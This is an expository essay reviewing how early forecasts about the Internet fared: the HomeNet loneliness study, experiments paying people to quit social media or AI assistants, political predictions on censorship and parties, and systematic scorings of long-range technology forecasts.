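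In 1982, Tydeman and colleagues warned that as people found others who shared their interests, "ties with traditional peer group members may break down", according to Pew Research Center. Christopher Scheer, who already worked at home over a network, complained in *The Nation* about spending more and more time in front of a monitor and begged someone to "unwire" him. Richard Sclove, who wrote about technology and democracy, worried that if people's friendships spread over a continent, they might lose the ability to govern their own town together, because they vote and pay taxes where they live.

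Few of these writers had measurements. Robert Kraut, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, was collecting some when he told a Pittsburgh newspaper in 1995 that networks seemed to make people both more and less parochial, and that "we don't know which is going to be dominant".

### The "Internet paradox"

In 1995 and 1996 Kraut's team gave computers and Internet access to 93 Pittsburgh families recruited through high school journalism programs and community groups. Software recorded how long each person spent online. Before they started, and again one to two years later, participants answered questions about loneliness, symptoms of depression, stress, time spent talking with their families and the number of people they kept in touch with.

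*Internet paradox* (1998) reports that, among 169 people in 73 households, those who used the Internet more came to talk less with their families, keep up with fewer people, and feel lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because the participants used the Internet mainly to communicate, which usually benefits people.

Most of the effects were small. *Internet use causes depression and loneliness*, a copy of the *New York Times* story on an online forum, gives them in plain units. One more hour online a week went with a rise of 0.03 on a depression scale that ran from 0 to 3, and a rise of 0.02 on a loneliness scale that ran from 1 to 5. It also went with a loss of 2.7 people from a social circle that averaged 66. For someone online five hours a week, that makes 0.15 points of depression, which is hard to notice, and a loss of about 13 acquaintances, which isn't.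 (Kiesler said the effects did grow in a straight line.)

The *Times* ran the story on its front page under the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace", according to ABC-CLIO. The researchers were more careful. In questions and answers that the Markle Foundation published, Kraut said they doubted the results would be the same in other periods, with lonelier people or with different services. Kiesler said the findings had surprised her because her research on offices had found benefits.

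Kraut's study did not establish cause and effect, although *In defense of the internet*, an essay on a Duke University site, treats it as the one study that had, and calls it probably the most influential in Internet research. Kraut argued that measuring the same people twice ruled out the possibility that lonely people had gone online more, and this was an advance on single surveys. But nobody had assigned people at random to use the Internet a lot or a little. A student who left school during the study might have lost touch with classmates and spent more time online, without one causing the other.

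### Why the first result faded

The team gave the families a third questionnaire in February 1998. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) reports on the 208 people who had answered at least two of the three questionnaires. The team also followed a new group for a year from February 1998, made up of 446 members of households that had recently bought a computer or a television. The abstract of the journal version, *Internet Paradox Revisited*, gives the group's size as 406.

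| Measure | Heavier users, first 12–18 months | Same families after 2–3 years | New group, 1998–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local social circle | Shrank | No overall effect | Grew (0.12) |
| Distant social circle | Shrank | No overall effect | Grew (0.15) |
| Contact with family | Less talk | No overall effect | More time face to face with family and friends (0.09) |
| Depressive symptoms | Rose | Rose at first, then fell | No overall effect reported |
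| Loneliness | Rose | Rose at first, then no effect | Fell for extraverts, rose for introverts |
| Stress | Rose | Rose | Rose very slightly (0.01) |

The numbers in brackets are regression coefficients. If they are in standard deviations, the usual unit, a person whose Internet use was one standard deviation above average gained 0.12 standard deviations in local friends. That would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile, so the later benefits were about as small as the earlier harms.

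This time the team had tried to run a randomized experiment, offering half of the computer buyers free Internet service and the rest $225. Within six months 84 percent of the people who got the money had gone online, as had 94 percent of those who got the service. The difference was too small to learn much from, so the team combined the two groups and compared heavy users with light ones, as before.

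Kiesler and colleagues' favoured explanation for the change is that the participants' friends had come online. The share of Americans with Internet access at home more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998. If a participant had 20 close friends and relatives scattered at random through the population, about five could get e-mail in late 1998, when 26 percent of households were online. At a quarter of that level, only one or two could. In 1995 a person who wanted to talk online mostly had to talk to strangers. Instant messaging and better health, hobby and community information also arrived during those years.

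Another possible explanation is that the participants learned to use the Internet better, or tired of chatting with strangers. Kiesler and colleagues concede that the follow-up of the original families can't separate a change in the Internet from a change in the people. The new group helps separate them, because many of its members were beginners and still did well, but it had fewer beginners and teenagers than the original families. The first result may also have been an accident of the sample, since the original families began with unusually busy social lives and so had more room to decline.

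The gains went mostly to people who already had good social lives. Extraverts who used the Internet a lot became less lonely and more involved in their communities, while introverts who did so became lonelier. Kraut told the *New York Times* that Internet use seemed to hurt introverts' "social connectedness" (quoted in Carnegie Mellon News, 2001). Sproull and Kiesler had expected people on the margins to gain most, and they may have been right about offices, where a shy employee in a branch still has colleagues and a reason to write to them.

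The new group also provides some evidence for two other forecasts. As its members got online, watching television was the only home activity that declined overall, as Hiltz and Turoff had predicted in 1978. Heavier users came to know slightly less about Pittsburgh and were less keen to stay there, which fits Sclove's worry.

### Paying people to quit

By the 2010s nearly everyone was online, and most of the debate had shifted to the effects of social media. Researchers could no longer find many people to introduce to the Internet, so they paid people to give up part of it. They chose at random who would do so, which let them separate the effects of use from other causes, something Kraut's team had failed to do in 1998.

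In an early experiment in 2018, economists led by Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They recruited 2,743 people, according to Space Daily's *When economists paid about 2,800 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts* (2026). Those who left became more satisfied with their lives, spent more time with their families and held less polarized political views, but most returned afterwards.

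The largest experiment took place before the 2020 American election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users for *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). They offered a random 27 percent of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one week, so all participants knew they were in a study about quitting. Afterwards they asked participants how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

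Quitting Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The average effect is equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Therapy, mindfulness courses and similar treatments have an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations. The Instagram result did not meet the team's standard for statistical significance after adjustment for the many other outcomes tested. Allcott and colleagues published the same main estimates in a journal in November 2026.

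The averages may hide larger effects on some people. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, which fits public fears about that platform. However, the team hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and a researcher who compares enough subgroups will usually find one that stands out. Among people who left Facebook, those over 35 gained most.

Kraut's explanation in 1998 was that time online crowded out time with friends. Leaving Facebook or Instagram hardly reversed this. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent only about nine minutes more a day off their phones. They became slightly happier, but this seems to have been because of something about these two apps rather than the time they took up. The team also applied standard non-experimental methods to its own data and got answers that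 were wrong in unpredictable directions, which is a good reason to be cautious about the 1998 study and most research on teenagers and screens.

Asking people to cut down works less well than paying them to stop. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments in which researchers asked more than 870 young adults to stay under 30 or 60 minutes a day. The request didn't improve their mental health, but most of them ignored the limit. In the first three experiments, people who had been spending nearly three hours a day cut back by only 12 to 29 minutes. The experiments therefore show that the advice was ineffective, but provide little evidence about what would happen if people followed it.

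At the other extreme, Direct Message News' *Cutting social media for one week dropped depressive symptoms 24.8 percent* (2026) describes a study of 373 young adults. The study had no control group, so some of the drop may come from people who joined at a bad moment and would have recovered anyway, or who expected to feel better. Reviews disagree. Dolan cites a 2025 analysis of 32 randomized trials that found a modest average gain in well-being, and other reviews that put the effect near zero. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* found that cutting back reduced symptoms. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson, a longstanding sceptic, argues in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health* (2026) that time on social media predicts "basically zero" about young people's mental health once researchers account for personality, family and school.

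None of these experiments tests the forecast that a society of network users would be lonelier or happier. A person who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay, but if everybody quit, they would find other ways to meet. Three economists came closer to a test by comparing American colleges that got Facebook at different times in 2004 and 2005. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health. Facebook had no news feed then, so the result may not apply to the later product.

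Kraut has since returned to his 1998 question as a co-author of *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half for two weeks and half for one day. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely and met more people in person, and was still less lonely two weeks after the experiment ended. Its general emotional state didn't change.

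This time the effect does seem to come from crowding out. More than four-fifths of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, and when they went without it, some asked friends and colleagues the questions they would have typed. The effect is small and only 442 people answered the last survey, so the study needs repeating. The result is also from 2026 and may not last, since the effects Kraut found in 1996 had mostly gone within three years.

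### Referenda and the two-party system

The political forecasts were bolder than those about friendship and easier to check. The table gives scores for the main ones. Tydeman and colleagues made the 1982 forecasts, which had a deadline of 1998.

| Claim | Strict rule | Lenient rule, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1982: regular electronic referenda on routine problems | Miss | Miss |
| 1982: videotex "might" end the two-party system | Miss | Miss |
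| 1982: news limited to what each household wants | Partial | Hit |
| 1982: a stream of information out of the home | Partial | Hit |
| 1993: networks defeat censorship | No date | Partial |
| 1996: governments can't rule cyberspace | No date | Miss |

Tydeman and colleagues imagined that citizens would "write their own electronic slates" and that perhaps hundreds of slates would replace the two parties. In 2024, candidates outside the two main parties won about 2 percent of the American presidential vote. Affection for the parties doesn't explain this, since more than 40 percent of Americans call themselves independents in Gallup's polls.

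The reason is mostly the voting system. In an American congressional district, whoever gets the most votes wins the only seat. Suppose 55 percent of the voters want roughly the same policies but split 30 to 25 between two slates. A rival slate with 45 percent wins, and the two losing groups have a strong reason to merge before the next election. The French political scientist Maurice Duverger described this pressure towards two parties in 1951, and a better way of forming slates does not remove it.

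In Italy, which allocates most parliamentary seats in proportion to votes, the Five Star Movement grew out of a comedian's blog, let its members choose candidates in online votes, and won about a third of the vote in 2018, more than any other party. Americans instead used the same tools to raise money and win nominations inside the Democratic and Republican parties. Tydeman and colleagues correctly predicted that voters would band together online, but they overlooked how election law would affect whether those voters formed new parties or worked within existing ones.

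Online voting has had little effect on turnout even where it exists. Estonians cast about half their votes online in the 2023 parliamentary election, but turnout was about 64 percent, roughly the same as in 2011, when far fewer people voted online.

### Could governments rule cyberspace?

On 8 February 1996 President Clinton signed a law that made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors over the Internet. The same day John Perry Barlow, a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, responded with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. Barlow told governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." The declaration is partly a demand, which nobody can check for accuracy, but it also contains a forecast. Barlow named China, Russia, Singapore and four Western countries that were setting up controls, and wrote that the controls would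 hold only "for a small time".

The claim had a technical basis. In 1993 John Gilmore, another founder of the same organization, told *Time* that "The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it." Packets do find another path when a line fails, but only if one exists, and a government can decide how many lines cross its border. A week before Barlow wrote, China's State Council had ordered all international traffic to go through government-provided channels.

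Governments could also reach the people who ran the services. In 2000 a French judge ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi objects. Yahoo said it couldn't tell who was French. Experts told the court that Yahoo could identify about 70 percent of French users by their Internet addresses, and nearly 90 percent if it also asked users whether they were French. Yahoo had an office in France, and it soon dropped the auctions.

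The American law did collapse in 1997, when the Supreme Court struck down most of it under the First Amendment. The court was part of one of the governments Barlow had told to leave cyberspace alone. Barlow replied "We all get older and smarter" when an interviewer asked about the declaration in 2004.

Studies of China show how a state can censor a network without closing it. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese sites before the censors got to them, and found that about 13 percent later disappeared. Harsh criticism of the leaders was no more likely to disappear than praise, so the censors apparently tolerated individual complaints, but they removed posts about events that might bring crowds into the streets.

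Gilmore's claim fits some evidence. When China blocked Instagram in 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, millions of users installed software to get round the block and then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years. But when the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave nearly 1,800 students in Beijing such software for free, almost half never used it. Those who did rarely looked at foreign news until the researchers encouraged them to. After that they kept reading it, and their opinions changed. Many people weren't trying to get past the censorship, though Gilmore had assumed they were, so a censor can keep them away from forbidden pages by making those pages slightly inconvenient to reach.

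Measures of Internet freedom have worsened, which counts against Barlow's forecast. Freedom House, an American nonprofit, asks experts to score about 70 countries each year for obstacles to access, limits on content and violations of users' rights. By 2025 the global average had fallen for fifteen years in a row. In 2024 China scored 9 points out of 100 and Iceland 94. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate Internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024.

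These figures compare the Internet only with its own past. A Chinese reader in 2026 can still find much more than the state newspapers printed in 1990, so the censorship forecast was partly right. Barlow's broader forecast was wrong, except perhaps about the copying of music and films, which governments have never managed to stop.

### Organizing online

Hiltz and Turoff's forecast of a "dramatic" effect on political groups was too vague to score, but Belson found that networks had already given their users some power to lobby. The best early case was a privacy campaign against the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax. In 1990 the two companies announced a set of disks with the names, addresses and buying habits of about 120 million Americans. Opponents spread the news by e-mail and Usenet, some 30,000 people asked to be left out, and the companies cancelled the product in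 January 1991.

Good evidence on protest came much later. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied the Russian protests of 2011 against election fraud. VK, Russia's main social network, had spread first among the founder's fellow students, so it caught on earlier in the towns they came from, for reasons unrelated to politics. The economists used this difference to estimate that a 10 percent increase in the number of VK users raised the chance of a protest in a city by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 percent. VK also seems to have increased support for the government, which suggests that it helped people gather without turning them against the regime.

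Getting people together proved less decisive than many had hoped. Egyptians organized partly on Facebook in January 2011 and brought down a president within three weeks, although the government shut off the Internet for five days. By 2014, however, a general was president. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist who counts such campaigns, found that about 65 percent of nonviolent movements succeeded in the 1990s and fewer than 34 percent after 2010. Chenoweth and the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci both suspect that movements that can assemble a crowd in days often skip the slow work of building an organization that can negotiate or survive arrests. Governments have also learned to watch the same networks. It's hard to separate these causes, but the falling success rate counts against forecasts that easier organizing would bring more democracy.

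### Custom news and the loss of privacy

Two of Tydeman and colleagues' early worries have held up well. They wrote that a news service could limit its bulletins to the topics a household cared about, and would then have no need to cover a variety of subjects or "present information in an objective fashion". Most people who get news from social media now see a selection made by software, and many publishers make their money from an audience on one political side.

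The further claim that custom news would divide a country is much less certain. Three economists found that polarization in the United States grew most among the oldest Americans, who used the Internet least. In another part of the 2020 election study, researchers replaced the usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones for three months. People saw different posts, but their political attitudes hardly changed. But in a smaller experiment on X in 2024, researchers moved hostile posts about the other party up or down in more than 1,200 users' feeds, and within ten days this changed how warmly those users felt about the other party by about two points out of a hundred. How much a feed divides people probably depends on what the company designs it to promote.

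Sclove's worry about towns has come closer to being true. The United States has lost more than a third of its newspapers since 2005, most of them small weeklies, largely because advertisers moved online. Readers can now easily find news about Washington, but often find none about their county council.

The privacy warning was the best of the 1982 political forecasts, and by 1995 others had made it more specific. Justin Hall, an early blogger, expected advertisers to use what they knew about people to choose which messages to send them: "They will know us, and they will manipulate us." Roy Want, who invented a badge that tracked office staff for Xerox, said that such devices would one day show their owners their location "wherever you are". The journalist who interviewed him added that they might also report it to someone else. Smartphones now do both. American companies spent about $259 billion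 on digital advertising in 2024, much of it targeted at individuals based on their records. Data brokers now sell far more extensive files than the cancelled Lotus disks.

Hall also wrongly forecast that we would "end up hating the Internet, and ourselves". In a 2018 Pew survey, 88 percent of American Internet users said the Internet had been mostly good for them, and 70 percent said it had been mostly good for society.

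### Why warnings held up better than verdicts

Warnings about particular harms have held up well. Online swindlers, surveillance, targeted manipulation and one-sided news all appeared. Claims about the overall effect, from Barlow's free civilization to the front-page story of a sad and lonely world, mostly didn't hold up.

The warnings held up partly because some of them, such as "swindlers will use this", could hardly fail. The same is true of "lonely people will find friends online" and of six of Hiltz and Turoff's predictions. The warnings from Want and from Tydeman and colleagues deserve more credit because they described how the harm would come about.

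Claims about the net effect are much harder to get right, because they add up gains and losses that fall on different people. Suppose 60 percent of users gain 0.1 standard deviations in well-being and 40 percent lose the same amount. The average effect is +0.02 (0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1). If the shares are reversed, it is −0.02. In both cases the network has helped millions of people and harmed millions of others, so you can't tell the two cases apart from anecdotes. A modest change in who is online or what they do there is enough to reverse the sign of the average, and something like this may have happened in Pittsburgh between 1996 and 1998.

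Rob Kling, a computer scientist who studied how organizations used computers, had a more basic criticism. In essays of the mid-1990s he described two popular kinds of writing about computers. Utopian writers imagined a new technology making everyone freer and more productive, while anti-utopian writers imagined it making everyone powerless. Kling thought both made the mistake of working out a whole society from what the machine could do, as though people had no choice in how it was used. The utopians left out conflict over who would pay and who would lose, and the anti-utopians left out people's ability to resist, bargain or find their own uses for the technology. Neither said much about the laws, employers and business models that would decide which features people got.

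Barlow, the 1982 forecast of a hundred slates and Hall's forecast of universal self-loathing all fit this description very well. Rheingold doesn't quite fit, since he made his hopes depend on free speech and the price of access. Kling wanted more "social realism", meaning close study of how real people used real systems. HomeNet was such a study, but its first result still misled people because researchers can only observe a system as it is at the time. So Kling's advice is better at ruling out bad forecasts than at producing good ones. Following it would have prevented the error in the two-party forecast, but wouldn't have shown in 1995 whether e-mail would make people lonely.

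### When the direction was foreseeable

A company may cause a harm that it didn't intend but could easily have predicted. Calling the harms of the Internet unintended consequences, as people often do, therefore doesn't mean that nobody could have seen them coming. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes unintended consequences from the *unanticipated* consequences that the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about in 1936. When Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists, most agreed that it was important to think about the side effects of their work, but hardly any did so routinely. They had no method for it, and universities rewarded them for publishing quickly.

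The loss of privacy was foreseeable in 1982, and so was its rough extent. Every request in a videotex system passed through the operator's computer, so recording it cost almost nothing. Advertisers already paid for much cruder information, households couldn't see the recording happen, and no American law stopped it. These conditions all favored collecting more data, and only a law could have changed that, which is why Europe's rules have at least slowed the loss.

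Censorship was harder to forecast, because networks gave new tools to both censors and the people trying to evade them. A forecaster in 1996 couldn't have known which side would win in general, but could have looked at who owned the lines into each country and what the police there could do to a company's staff. That would have given roughly the right answer for China and for Iceland.

Nobody could have predicted whether internet use would make people more or less lonely. People can spend time online instead of seeing friends, or use it to reach them. Which is more common depends on how many of a person's friends are online, how the service is designed and whether the person is shy. All three changed within a few years, and companies changed the design whenever they liked. The sensible forecast was the one Kraut gave the Pittsburgh newspaper in 1995, but it was not the kind of forecast that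 makes the front page.

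## What systematic scorings of long-range forecasts found

Barlow's declaration and Stoll's column are famous, but two forecasts can't show how often forecasters are right. Measuring that requires gathering forecasts by a rule that ignores how they turned out, then scoring all of them. A few researchers have done this since the early 1980s, mostly for forecasts about technology in general. The share they found to have come true ranges from under 10 percent to more than 75 percent.

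### Telephones and the early Web

In 1983, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool published one of the earliest of these studies, comparing 186 predictions about the telephone from a 65-year period with what happened. Book and Frontani, who borrowed his method, report in *Forecasting the Internet* that Pool found the best predictions came from people who considered the technology and the market together. Few predictions contained any market analysis, and Pool had trouble saying what else made some forecasters better than others.

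In an 1878 letter to British investors, Alexander Graham Bell described wires running from homes, shops and factories to a central office, which would connect any two of them on request. Engineers could build this system, and customers had a reason to pay for it. A year later William Preece, a senior engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee that Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of messenger boys. Preece knew the technology but considered only the existing market.

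The main weakness of Pool's study is that it covers only the telephone, which succeeded. Predictions about one successful product can't show whether market analysis would have warned investors away from a failure. AT&T had plenty of engineers and market researchers when it forecast a million Picturephones, and the product still failed.

In 2002 Book and Frontani and twelve students at Elon University applied Pool's method to the Internet. They searched a newspaper database, *The New York Times*, *Wired* and Nicholas Negroponte's book *Being Digital*, and found 244 predictive statements from 1993 to 1995. They sorted the statements into Pool's four types:

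- Type A: people will use the Internet in a certain way.
- Type B: people will use it in a certain way, and this will change society.
- Type C: wide use of the Internet will change society.
- Type D: anything else.

The coders agreed with each other 89 to 100 percent of the time. The statements leaned slightly more towards type A than Pool's had, but the difference wasn't significant.

Book and Frontani gave no grades because they thought most of the statements were too loosely worded to measure, but a few can be scored. In 1992 Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the Internet's rules for exchanging data, forecast 100 million American users by the end of the decade, and in 1994 he forecast 300 million worldwide. The International Telecommunication Union's figures show roughly 280 million users at the end of 1999 and 400 million a year later, with a little over 100 million in the United States.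 Both of Cerf's forecasts were about right, while Negroponte's guess of a billion was more than twice the true number.

Elon University didn't grade its larger database of early-1990s predictions either, because the compilers thought it was too soon to tell. That was reasonable in 2003, but most of the predictions are now more than thirty years old.

### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

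Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000* in 1967. It lists one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. A scorer can check the whole list against a single deadline, so forecasts are not selected for their later fame.

For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight judges with scientific, industrial and academic backgrounds to rate each forecast from 1 to 5. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 wrong, and 5 "What were they thinking?" About 45 percent of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning their average rating was 2 or lower.

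Under this rule, a forecast can fail even when most judges thought it had come true. If six of eight judges gave a forecast a 2 and the other two gave it a 3, the average would be 2.25 and the forecast would fail.

About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were accurate, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. Three of the four best-rated forecasts were for cheap high-capacity communication, "pervasive business use of computers" and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst included forecasts of human hibernation lasting months and of mining with nuclear explosives.

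Albright's explanation is that computing was already growing steadily more capable and cheaper by 1967. Anyone who extended the trend could see that businesses would have far more computing power. This fits the record of network forecasts, whose claims about cost and capability did well. But the people who expected millions of American homes to have videotex by 1990 could see the same trend. Falling chip prices make it likely that somebody will sell something useful, but forecasters can't tell from them which product people will buy.

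The 80 percent figure is also less reliable than it looks. The hundred forecasts covered nine fields, or about eleven per field on average, and in a field of that size the gap between 80 and 50 percent is only three or four forecasts. The deadline was also generous. Satellite television counted as a hit because it had arrived by 2000, although LINK Resources had wrongly expected it in American homes by 1985. Some of the hits were probably easy, since large companies were already using computers in 1967. Muehlhauser points out that nobody polled other experts about the same hundred innovations at the time, so there is no baseline to compare the forecasts with.

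Kahn and Wiener gave a rough idea of their confidence. They wrote that a responsible opinion could be found that each innovation was very likely, and that they would "probably agree with about 90–95 per cent" of those estimates. They also listed 25 less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is five-to-one odds, or 83 percent, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave each item on the main list a higher probability than that. If so, they expected at least 83 correct forecasts and got about 45.

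### Sixteen documents and a random guess

Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization where Muehlhauser works, wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts, so it commissioned a larger study from a consulting firm. The result, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), covers 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. They came from 16 documents that Open Philanthropy chose, most of them government and United Nations reports. The firm's researchers tried to check each forecast against published data, usually from two sources, and succeeded for 435.

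A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. About 35 percent succeeded. Forecasts that looked more than twenty years ahead succeeded as often as those that looked ten years ahead, but the rule allowed them a margin of error two or three times as wide.

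| Method | Successful forecasts |
|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 38 of 80 (48 percent) |
| Extending a trend by judgment | 15 of 37 (41 percent) |
| Computer or mathematical models | 41 of 109 (38 percent) |
| Scenarios | 40 of 133 (30 percent) |
| Asking experts | 10 of 61 (16 percent) |

The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. The gap between trends and experts is consistent with Albright's explanation, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from one document, a 1964 RAND study that used the Delphi method. That study may have had a poor panel or asked harder questions. Some of its forecasts were also hard to interpret. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) quotes one that "a central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Thousands of people could reach such a facility through a network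 early in that period, but billions couldn't until long after it, so whether the forecast was right depends on what "wide access" means.

Mullins concluded that every method beat an uninformed guess, which the study estimated would succeed 21 percent of the time. The statistical test doesn't show this. It assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing, and the data didn't rule that out, but a method can pass such a test without being better than guessing. After Mullins removed some extreme cases, the experts had 10 successes in 58, where guessing would have produced about 12. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, didn't find the 21 percent figure convincing, since it depends on assumptions about how early or late an event could have happened.

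An earlier project by the same firm had studied only technology forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than others, but the data did not show why.

The highest score in an outside review, an average accuracy of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, comes from the much narrower field of military technology. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, asked experts to rate 1990s forecasts of the weapons and equipment of 2020. Armies read such forecasts before deciding what to buy, so some may have come true because armies believed them. Both reviewers also worked for the US Army's research laboratory.

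### Surveys that their organizers reviewed

Elon University and the Pew Research Center have surveyed technology experts about the future of the Internet since 2004. Four of the surveys asked about 2020, and in December of that year *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) reviewed eight of the predictions. The table covers seven of them. It omits the eighth, about virtual reality, which has no comparable percentage. Virtual reality spread less than some of the experts had expected.

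| Prediction for 2020 | Asked in | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet use enhances human intelligence | 2009–10 | 81% agreed | Researchers still disagree |
| Institutions become much more efficient and responsive | 2009–10 | 72% agreed | Partial at best |
| English displaces some other languages | 2011 | 57% disagreed | Majority right: most people use the Internet in their own language |
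| Social tolerance advances greatly, largely because of the Internet | 2007–08 | 56% disagreed | Depends on the kind of tolerance |
| Few lines separate work from personal time, "and that's OK" | 2007–08 | 56% agreed | Right about the lines, doubtful about "OK" |
| Anyone anywhere can get a very cheap mobile connection | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | Mostly right about coverage, less so about cost |
| Technology firms protect users from governments | 2011 | 51% agreed | Some did, some helped governments |

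Vogels and colleagues described developments since each survey without applying a scoring rule, so the verdicts in the last column are rough. For example, the evidence on tolerance is mixed. Americans' support for same-sex marriage rose from 40 to 67 percent between 2008 and 2020 in Gallup's polls, but hostility between the political parties also grew.

In Elon University's news release *Digital Life 2020* (2020), Lee Rainie, who directed Pew's Internet research, called most of the experts' predictions "striking in their accuracy." But five of the seven majorities were between 51 and 57 percent, so even when those majorities were right, an expert picked at random was only slightly more likely to be right than a coin flip. The experts agreed strongly on just two predictions, about intelligence and institutions. Both were about social consequences, and neither clearly came true.

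The same release said that people had vastly underappreciated the Internet's effects on intelligence and emotion. Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future, who had been among the optimists about intelligence, admitted having "entirely missed" emotion. He said futurists had thought of the Internet as a technology of the mind and had taken "mind" to mean intelligence. The organizers had made the same assumption when they asked whether Google makes people stupid. Scoring only the answers does not reveal omissions like this in the questions.

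The organizers reviewed their own surveys and picked the eight predictions themselves. The experts were volunteers, and the group changed from one survey to the next. Several of the experts interviewed again in 2020 were ones who had turned out to be right, which makes the experts as a whole look better than they were.

### Three science fiction writers

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, explains that he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because he wanted to score people who had thought about the future but weren't famous for being right about it. The three were known as the "Big Three" of science fiction and were famous for their stories.

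Arb Research, a small firm, scored the predictions in 2022, using only nonfiction. It collected 475 files, about a third of what the three had written, and found the predictions by searching and reading. Paid scorers marked each one right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1, for something already widely known, to 5, for something no trend pointed to. Most predictions had no date, so Arb gave them the average time span of the same author's dated ones. Karnofsky counted only predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead.

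Arb also classified each prediction as purely about what technology could do or about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives figures for all predictions and for the purely technological ones, so subtracting gives the figures for the rest. The table leaves out ambiguous cases.

| Writer | Technology alone | Technology with economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 right (73%) | 12 of 37 right (32%) |
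| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers did better on claims about technology alone. If the ambiguous cases count as wrong, the gap narrows to 42 percent against 31. This is the closest any of these studies comes to directly comparing technical and social claims, though the second column mixes economic and cultural claims.

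Whether a forecast counts as a claim about technology or about its consequences also depends on how the scorer reads it. In 1964 Clarke predicted that communications satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth, and that perhaps within fifty years a man could conduct his business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. Arb marked this right, as a claim about technology. Karnofsky agreed, assuming Clarke meant a business call. If Clarke meant that a London executive could move to Bali and lose nothing, the claim was about the consequences for work, and in 2014 it was still mostly wrong.

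Language models may make this kind of scoring less work. For *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* (2025), Spicer had OpenAI's o1 language model extract and score the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. Of the ten predictions that matched Arb's, seven received the same score, and the model was generally harsher. It missed four that Arb had found. Two of those were about birth rates, and the model probably missed them because Spicer had told it to extract only predictions related to technology.

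### Why reviewers disagree

Scorers disagree partly because they use different rules, as repeated scorings of *The Year 2000* show. Albright's judges accepted about 45 of the book's hundred innovations. The futurist Andy Hines had expected a better result, because reviews of his own and his colleagues' forecasts had found about 67 percent correct. He graded Kahn and Wiener's list himself, as strictly as he could, and found that 49 innovations had clearly happened and another 25 had come close, so a lenient scorer could have reported 74 percent. Mullins checked 32 forecasts from the same book and accepted 12, or 38 percent, though these were not all from the list of innovations.

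The choice of scorer can make a much bigger difference. By Hines's account, the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that 78 percent of his own predictions were exactly right and only 3 percent wrong. A 2013 project that scored his predictions for 2009 found about as many false as true, according to Karnofsky, and a follow-up on his predictions for 2019 found nearly three times as many false as true. A software engineer who graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions judged 7 percent correct. These reviewers used different lists, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Kurzweil, whose reputation was at stake, gave by far the highest one.

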